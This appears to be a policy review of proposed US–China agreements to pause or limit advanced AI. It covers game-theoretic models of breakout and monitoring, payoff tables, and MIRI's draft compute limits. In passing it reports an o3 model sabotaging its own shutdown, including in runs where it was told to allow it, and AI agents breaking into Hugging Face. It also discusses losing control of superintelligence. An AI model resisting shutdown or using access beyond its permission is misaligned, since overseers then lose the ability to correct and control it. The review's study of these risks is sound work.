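At the present pace of research, a lead of six to eight months looks far too short to disarm a nuclear power, since the satellites and interceptors alone would take years to build. The two camps disagree mainly about whether AI could speed up research and production so much that countermeasures would come too late. No evidence yet available could settle this.

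Governments may act before anyone settles whether a breakout could be decisive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if a disarming strike is a fantasy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments are likely to judge the balance of power differently. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute an all-out race to the expectation that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A treaty therefore has to reassure a government that thinks a breakout could be decisive, whether or not it is right.

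### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a way to calculate how much time such a government would have. Gan models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. If the follower secretly resumes improving its AI, it eventually reaches the level where the leader stopped, and the leader has to find out and restart before then.

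In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. It supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, but the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own slower research.

For a follower whose own research runs at constant speed, Gan derives a simple formula:

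catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops, so a follower that relies heavily on diffusion has a large u. When u is about 3.9, catching a halted leader takes twice as long as the original lead. In the full model, a follower six months behind likewise takes 12 months to catch up. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from proposals by the AI Futures Project and fitted the diffusion rate to them, so the 12 months are an assumption of the model, not a finding about China.

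### What cheating pays

Catch-up time shows how quickly a country could gain from cheating. To find out whether it would cheat, Gan assigns a value to each possible outcome. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally if both pause or both race. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and racing subtracts 0.8. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all the value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race.

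| Outcome for one country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not answer | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by the value, minus the cost. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Gan states that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence, so the payoffs illustrate the logic and do not measure what Washington or Beijing wants.

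The last two rows also show why a threat to respond would be credible here. A country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Monitoring changes the choice by making an unanswered breakout less likely. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce once a country is cheating, and let w be the response window in months. If findings arrive at random, the chance that none arrives within the window is e^(−mw). A cheater gets 3.2 in that case and 1.0 if a finding arrives in time. Compliance pays at least as well when

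1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

With a window of 12 months, monitors need to make about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average, to deter a breakout. At that rate they would catch a breakout in time in only 32 per cent of cases, which is enough because a caught cheater loses so much.

Deterrence in this sense is a weak guarantee, because a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, a government that wanted to hold that chance to 10 per cent would need ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, findings a month, which is six times as much monitoring.

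The countries also have to be willing to pay. In the baseline, each country's monitoring bill is 27 times m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than an open race, so neither country will accept a treaty that costs it more than 1.5:

m ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556 findings a month

A treaty can work only if deterrence requires no more monitoring than this limit. The required monitoring equals the limit when 0.383/w = 0.0556, which gives a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the treaty is worth to its members. The 10 per cent standard is unattainable from the start because it requires more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

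Meeting both conditions makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. Even after both sides accept a treaty, racing by both remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan's main result is that the response window gets shorter during a pause that both countries honour. Neither side's AI improves, so the visible gap stays the same, but both go on adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that begins a year into the pause would therefore do research twice as fast as one that began on the first day. Its catch-up time falls by less than half, because diffusion does not grow with compute.

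| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 24 the countries could still buy enough monitoring to deter a breakout, but the treaty would then be worth 0.699 to each, less than the 1.0 from racing. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

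A fixed standard of inspection would fail in the same way. Suppose the parties design a system that finds any breakout within ten months. That is soon enough for a breakout on the first day of the pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but too late for one that begins a year in, when the follower needs only 8.61 months. American officials considered this kind of problem in 1989 when they assessed how to verify the START nuclear treaty. Gan notes that they separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

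### What would give the treaty more time

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and how quickly the parties can restart development. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and cooperation would last until month 31.8. By then, the example's 36-month pause would be too close to its end for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the treaty could not begin. If the leader needed two months to resume development after a finding of a breach, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

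The parties could also make cooperation more valuable. Gan considers a term that requires the follower to match the leader's safety research for as long as both comply. In the simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, the same reduction lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to about 2.6. Each country then has less to gain from cheating and is willing to do more to prevent it, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The improvement holds if the added inspections raise the cost of monitoring by less than 27 per cent.

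Slower growth in compute would also help, since the response window shrinks only because the follower's research capacity keeps growing. In this model, a treaty that froze each country's chips as well as its AI would keep the window at a constant length. Gan may have set the growth rate too high. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold each year, well above Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold for newly sold chips. But growth could also be faster than the model assumes. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

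### Closer compute, less time

The most important result for a symmetric treaty concerns what happens as the follower's compute approaches the leader's. Gan keeps the six-month lag in capability but makes the follower rely more on its own research and less on diffusion. Because research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, each case corresponds to a follower with a certain share of the leader's compute.

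| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Monitoring needed, compared with the baseline | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (baseline) | 12.0 | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 9.1 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 2.0 | Never starts |
| 100% | 4.4 | 2.7 | Never starts |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This calculation leaves out diffusion, which would shorten the catch-up time further. At the baseline cost, neither country would pay for a treaty. If the cost were halved, a treaty could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

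The baseline follower is also much weaker than China. Its own research is no faster than 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, while estimates of China's compute range from about 14 to 20 per cent of the American total. The row at 18 per cent is therefore a better match, and in that row cooperation lasts two and a half months. Differences in how the two countries divide their chips between research and serving customers could move this figure either way, but month 18.9 is probably too optimistic for the present balance.

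The compromise ratio of 5:3 from the Washington Naval Treaty has the same problem. A follower with 60 per cent of the leader's compute and a six-month lag would catch up in about five and a half months, which is again shorter than the critical window. Letting the follower grow to the leader's level before both make equal cuts would cause the same problem well before the two were level.

Parity therefore conflicts with stability. China's principle of equal rights and the American Congress's old demand for equal numbers both favour equal ceilings, but the leader is safer against a breakout when the follower has less compute. A leader that gave up its lead in compute would need much better monitoring in place before the follower's stock grew, so an equal treaty depends on making verification easier.

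The follower also has a security problem, which Gan treats much more briefly. The baseline gives the follower 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader, however little compute the follower has. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and the leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4. The model also assumes that a follower that answers in time gets an equal share of control. A country with a fifth of its rival's chips might reasonably doubt this, and could see more compute as the only way to make its threat to respond believable.

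### When both have equally capable AI

A pause is even harder to enforce if the two countries' systems are equally capable when it begins. The cheater has no gap to close, so any secret advance puts it ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout that succeeds immediately.

Section 4.5 of Gan's paper therefore changes the question from how long a cheater needs to catch up to how far ahead it must get. Let Δ be the size of a decisive lead, measured in months of progress at full speed from the start of the pause. For a breakout that begins in month d, the response window is

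window = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / 2^(d/12)]

If a decisive lead is 12 months of progress, the window for answering a breach is 12 months on the first day, 7.02 months after a year and 3.86 months after two years. Cooperation is possible until month 12.4. If a decisive lead is nine months, cooperation ends at month 5.7, and if it is six months, cooperation can never start. If a breakout is decisive only when it reaches AI that surpasses human experts in every field, which is 18 months of progress away, cooperation lasts until month 22.8.

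Negotiators could treat the dispute about decisive advantage as a disagreement over the size of Δ. A government that agrees with Fearon would set Δ very high, or deny that any lead is decisive, and could accept parity with modest inspections. A government that agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang might set Δ at a few months and find parity intolerable. The treaty could fail even if only one government held the second view, because each decides for itself whether the monitoring is sufficient.

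### How much the dates depend on assumptions

In the main example, Gan stipulates that a breakout is decisive, so being overtaken counts as losing even if the follower's lead is temporary. In the underlying simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that waits for the full 36 months. But the leader still reaches the highest level of AI first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. This breakout would fail if winning meant reaching that level first. The example fits only a lead that its owner could use quickly, for an attack or coercion.

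The dates also depend heavily on how the countries would share control after an open race. If the leader expected 60 per cent instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the last month would fall from 18.9 to 2.9. If the leader expected only 45 per cent, the last month would rise to 25.7.

A more dangerous race does not always make a treaty easier to sustain. The simulation puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent under a 36-month pause, while the game uses 40 and 10 per cent. With the simulation's figures, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep pausing than join such a dangerous race. The follower would know this and could cheat without fear of the leader restarting. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation holds only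 from then until month 10.4.

Gan presents the calibration as illustrative. The model assumes that findings are always true and public, and it examines one round of decisions at a time, so it leaves out the chance that repeated renewals would build a habit of compliance. Its monitoring costs include resources but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, even though near-equal rivals would need the most inspection and might have the most to hide.

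## Whether equal restraint serves each side

In Gan's game, a state gains by advancing while its rival holds back. Several other writers dispute this assumption, arguing that a race is so dangerous that even its likely winner would do better if both sides held back.

One argument for equal restraint has four premises: a race exposes each state to defeat, war and losing control of the AI; neither state can be sure of winning; if both hold back, they avoid much of the danger and the leader keeps its lead; and each can check that the other is complying. If all four are true, a state would choose equal restraint out of self-interest alone.

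### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues say a race carries a triple risk of defeat, war and losing control of the technology. Past arms races also carried the first two risks. The third is new, and they think it could be far worse because both rivals and everyone else would lose.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that fear of a decisive advantage could lead to war. If AI could disarm a nuclear power, that power might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival could build such a system. The racing state could escape this threat in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what AI could do, but then they would not be racing. It might hide its project, but its buildings, power use and hiring would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

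Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and bombing a nuclear-armed country over apparently harmless research would be an extraordinary gamble. They still think a state might take that risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States accepted such a risk in the Cuban Missile Crisis to keep missiles out of Cuba. President Kennedy thought the crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

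*The Manhattan Trap* argues that anyone who expects AI to be decisive should also expect it to be hard to control, though it does not estimate the probability of losing control. An AI that could defeat any army would be the worst kind to lose control of. It would have to improve very quickly to outrun every rival, leaving little time to develop and test safeguards. Even an AI that stayed under control would give a few officials or executives a decisive advantage over their own country, so an American victory could end democracy in the United States.

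A government could accept that AI will be decisive and still trust its engineers to control it. Rendall and colleagues point to rule-breaking by current systems, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. This evidence is enough to justify caution, but it does not give a government an estimate of the risk to weigh against the benefits of winning.

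A pause might also improve safety less than its advocates expect. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the opposing argument that safety researchers need the most capable systems to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

### Whether the leader can count on winning

The United States has reason to think it would win a race, since it has several times China's compute and better models. Aschenbrenner recommended in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead, spend part of it on safety when necessary and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking it, and Washington could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. American leaders would also have to care enough about safety to give up part of their lead.

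The lead is also hard to protect. *Against racing to AGI* cites a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and the paper considers a quick rise to level four or five unlikely. A rival that could steal a finished model would not need to match the leader's spending on research.

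China may not be racing for superintelligence, though the evidence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues find that it does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. On the other hand, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered calls for a ban by citing the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. It considers such certainty unrealistic, partly because each state's conduct influences the other's.

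### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma such as Gan's, racing is the better choice for a state whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, a state does better by holding back if its rival also holds back, and races only because it fears that the rival will. *Against racing to AGI* changes the payoffs in stages, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

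| Outcome for one state | Payoff according to advocates of racing | After counting the dangers of a race and doubts about winning | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper, only the order of the numbers matters, so its argument depends on the final step. In the middle column, a state gets 3 from either racing alone or joint restraint, but it does better by racing if its rival races. Any doubt about the rival would therefore still tip it towards racing. Restraint becomes clearly better only when the final step raises its value to 5, and part of that increase depends on the kind of cooperation that a treaty would have to achieve.

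With the payoffs in the last column, holding back is worthwhile if the rival is at least one-third likely to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* assigns 10 to joint restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone, which lowers the required probability to one-ninth. It concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still keep both states in a treaty. That conclusion depends on how much better joint restraint is than a mutual race, and the paper's values are illustrative.

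They also explain why a government might build superintelligence despite fearing it. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build the technology if it does not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. A treaty that cut the chance of China building it below 10 per cent would reverse the choice.

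### When a moratorium beats racing

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for self-interest to favour a moratorium. In their model, a leading state and a following state each choose to race or pause. A safe win gives the winner 1 and, if the winner takes everything, gives the loser 0. An uncontrolled superintelligence gives both states −C, so a C of 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

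A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. The authors take the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, which vary widely. Racing against a paused rival also multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5 in the paper's main case. For two equal states, the formulas give these payoffs:

| Outcome for one state | Its chance of winning | Payoff | Payoff if C is 3 |
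|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races alone | 82% | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.327 |
| Both race | 50% | 0.425 − 0.150C | −0.025 |
| It pauses alone | 18% | 0.182 − 0.123C | −0.185 |

A state does better under joint restraint than by racing alone once C reaches about 1.6. It would pause against a racing rival only once C reaches about 8.9. Between these values the states are in a trust dilemma, with two stable outcomes: both states pause, or both race.

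The general conditions for pausing depend on q, a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. A state will pause if its rival pauses and C ≥ 5.18q − 1, or if its rival races and C ≥ 19.73q − 1. Applying these conditions to both states gives the following outcomes.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
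|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | C below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

In this model, a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because a joint pause leaves its chance of winning unchanged and removes the risk. The follower is harder to persuade, since racing while the leader is paused is its best chance to get ahead. The follower is therefore the main obstacle to a moratorium in the model, although in practice the loudest objections come from the United States.

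Pausing becomes easier if the prize is smaller or the technology less certain. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, equal states will pause together once C reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty has almost the same effect, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of C are rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite public letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes created since 2023. The polls are mostly American, and the institutes show only that governments wanted to study the danger. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and it is not independent of *Against racing to AGI* and the triple-risk paper, because the philosopher Leonard Dung is an author of all three. Two of his co-authors on the preprint are affiliated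 with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### If delay is costly or the danger small

The model leaves out the losses from delay. Advanced AI might cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that people would be better off getting these benefits sooner. If each state lost a tenth of the value of winning during a joint pause, equal states would need a C of about 2.4 to prefer the pause, up from 1.6. A government that expected AI to transform its economy within a few years might expect to lose much more by waiting.

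*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a treaty needs to restrict only superintelligence projects, which countries do not yet depend on, and could leave ordinary AI alone. This would reduce the treaty's economic cost if inspectors could tell the two apart. But the companies most likely to reach superintelligence are those selling today's best models, and they use the same chips for both, so a limit low enough to be safe could still be expensive.

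The assumed 15 per cent risk matters even more. In the model, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed, so the required C never becomes very high. A sceptic would say that a state could race fast and still be fairly safe. If racing brought the same advantage with only a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, equal states would need a C of about 38 to prefer a joint pause. Some people would set C far higher than that for human extinction, but a government that expected a serious accident rather than extinction would probably race.

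### A rival that is behind and might cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject a treaty even though they take the danger seriously. Their essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven runs. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important, but they object to doing so jointly with China.

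Some argue that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not obey it. The second is that China is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain if others slowed down while it sped up.

The second reason depends largely on the first. If China also slowed down, it would gain only to the extent that the treaty's terms or the spread of American methods let it catch up. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of bad faith is China's conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. These cases justify strict inspection, but they do not show that China would cheat on a treaty it expected to protect it from an American breakout.

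The essay's other main argument is that negotiators cannot count and cap AI as they would missiles. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein, with no change that an inspector could see. The resources that matter are computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and the authors maintain that inspections and ceilings would not work for any of them. According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the essay containing this argument, and the authors edited it.

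*The Manhattan Trap* agrees with much of this. It draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. The problem is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout society. The paper therefore predicts that arms control for AI in general will fail. It argues that controls on superintelligence are more promising, because such a project would probably need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. It acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make such a project harder to detect.

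Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States and its allies deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent. This policy also depends on tracking chips, and they concede that present controls leak badly. But denial tolerates leaks better than a treaty would, because a few thousand smuggled chips would only narrow the American lead, whereas the same number hidden under a treaty might support a breakout. The essay reports estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Denial would therefore delay the problem of what happens when China can make its own chips without settling it, and Washington's bargaining position might be weaker by then.

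### Who keeps the lead

Even if two governments trusted the inspectors, they might not agree on terms. Friedman distinguishes a shared interest in avoiding disaster from a bargain that each side has reason to keep. The governments would still have to settle who stays ahead, who sees frontier research, who sets the limits and who gains when development speeds up again. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman expects Washington to reject terms like these and Beijing to reject terms that preserve an American lead.

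Roussel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a pause leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged. Their formulas can also show what happens when a treaty changes it. The table assumes that the leader has a 75 per cent chance of winning a race and that a cheater acts before the treaty's terms have changed the odds. It gives the lowest C at which each state would rather honour the treaty than break it. The cheater races alone if there are no checks, but its rival starts racing too if the cheating is detected promptly.

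| Leader's chance of winning under the treaty | Leader, no checks | Follower, no checks | Leader, prompt detection | Follower, prompt detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 61% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Without checks, each side resists terms that favour the other, and a treaty is easiest to keep if it lets the follower partly catch up. If both governments put C at 1, none of the three divisions would hold without checks, but all three would hold with prompt detection. Friedman writes that verification cannot create room for a bargain when one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. The calculation suggests it sometimes can, because what a state will accept depends partly on what it could gain by cheating.

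The calculation omits the drawbacks of inspection. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one open to foreigners. An international scheme could expose sensitive research, constrain the military and weaken the Party's control. Better information about the risks of AI would not change their minds if they cared more about avoiding these losses.

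Friedman proposes starting with narrow steps that either side can reverse. The two countries could notify each other of certain activities, allow limited access to declared civilian data centres, test models together for specific catastrophic abilities and conditionally relax some export controls. Each step would risk less of the American lead than a grand bargain would, but would also do less to stop a race.

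Rendall and colleagues would begin with joint research on safety, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about its permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could likewise share AI safety methods without waiting for a treaty. Sharing them avoids the dispute over who leads, but both countries could keep racing and might have too little time to use what they learned.

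People who fear advanced AI disagree mainly about whether inspectors could catch a cheater and whether a joint pause would preserve the American lead. Proof that inspectors could find a hidden project in time would answer much of Dodge and Hochberg's case. It would not persuade a government that considers the danger small or the losses from waiting too great, and it might make Beijing more reluctant if the inspections had to reach deep into the Chinese state.

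## What the parties would promise: a ban or a shared pace

Two proposals set out in detail what the United States and China would promise each other. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would instead have both countries advance at a common pace, with a pause along the way. MIRI's draft would limit the size of training runs and stop the research that makes them more productive, while Plan A would let compute grow enormously and make the research public.

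### MIRI's limits on training

Each party to the MIRI draft would promise not to develop, deploy or seek superintelligence, and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. For legal purposes, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that, so under the draft anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and could not escape by arguing that the model was harmless.

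The limits are amounts of compute. The last column of this table shows how long each run would take on 16 H100s working at half their top 16-bit speed.

| Activity | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 15 days |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 15 days to 4 years |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 4 years |
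| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than about 5 months |

Scher and colleagues set the training limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Several near-frontier models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used only four or five times as much compute. Scher and colleagues also expected better algorithms and data to make a run of that size more productive by the time an agreement took effect. The limit is very low for a leading company. A company with a million H100 chips could in principle reach it in a little over half an hour.

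The draft sets a lower limit for post-training, and it counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Such a model starts with the abilities its developers gave it, so even a modest amount of extra training could take it past the old frontier. The limit would affect much of the industry's work, because so much of its compute now goes to post-training.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related version of the text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run began, the developer's government would send an international agency the training code and an estimate of the compute, and would give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could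 extend the deadline as often as it liked. During training, the agency could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The agency's council could also exempt uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing by a two-thirds vote, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The agreement would also require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. *A Tentative Draft* notes that individuals rarely own that many chips, so the rule would leave hobbyists and most small users alone. It gives governments 120 days to find the larger clusters and move them. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if a fast enough network joined them or they shared a task.

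The limit on clusters helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen chips outside the declared sites could finish a permitted small run in two weeks, but would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The protection is weaker for post-training, where the same 16 chips could exceed the limit of 10²³ FLOP in about five months. Scher and colleagues' text makes this harder by limiting memory as well as speed. An undeclared cluster could have at most 1,280 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes in 16-bit format before training starts.

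### Why the ban extends to research

Fixed limits on compute would not stop capabilities from improving if researchers kept finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep models at the same level, the parties would have to lower both main limits at that rate.

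| Years of continued research | Training limit needed (FLOP) | Cluster limit needed (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

Within three years, inspectors would have to track individual chips, and soon afterwards ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. A treaty that limited only compute would therefore become either ineffective or intolerably intrusive.

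Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, which equals nearly two years of average progress. Steady progress would give the parties time to lower the limits, but a jump could make the limits too high with little warning. An approach other than deep learning, which all current frontier models use, might need far less compute from the start.

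The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. Developers could still work on narrow applications. For runs above 10²² FLOP, they could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the restrictions would directly affect the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to contribute to the restricted research.

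They admit that restricting research is controversial and usually a bad idea. It is also hard to define what they want to forbid. A method for training a medical model on less data might also work for a general one, and somebody would have to decide whether to allow the research before it was done. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, a team member objected that limits on what researchers may tell each other would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

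Another participant in that discussion raised a problem for any scheme that keeps dangerous research secret but shares it between the two governments. If researchers found a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know about it and each could use it in secret. A complete ban avoids this only as long as nobody makes the discovery. Once somebody does, inspectors would have little left to monitor under a treaty that relies on watching large, visible data centres.

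### What a long halt would give up

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk leaks, and create some openings for authoritarian government. A state that knows where every large cluster is and tracks AI researchers could misuse that power. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse in this respect because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

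The size of these losses depends on how long the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to need decades, because they think making AI pursue the intended goals is hard and nobody can say how hard. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would consider lifting the restrictions once researchers had solved such problems reliably for years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to build it.

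*Introducing Plan A* gives four reasons to avoid such a long halt. The agreement might collapse before anyone had made good use of it. A hidden project would have longer to reach superintelligence. Chips and algorithms would improve until a university could train a dangerous model on its own computers. And the world would go longer without AI's help against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

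MIRI's draft would restrict research to address the third of these concerns, so whether a sceptic thinks a halt lasting decades is possible depends largely on how well they expect those restrictions to work. The fourth depends on how much today's models can already do, since the agreement would let people keep using them. A government that thought existing AI could bring most of the medical and economic benefits would expect to lose less by stopping than one that thought those benefits required much better systems.

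Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute has warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That objection concerns the United States stopping alone and is much weaker against a joint halt. The institute also predicts less innovation and more power for bureaucracies, and a joint halt would not avoid either.

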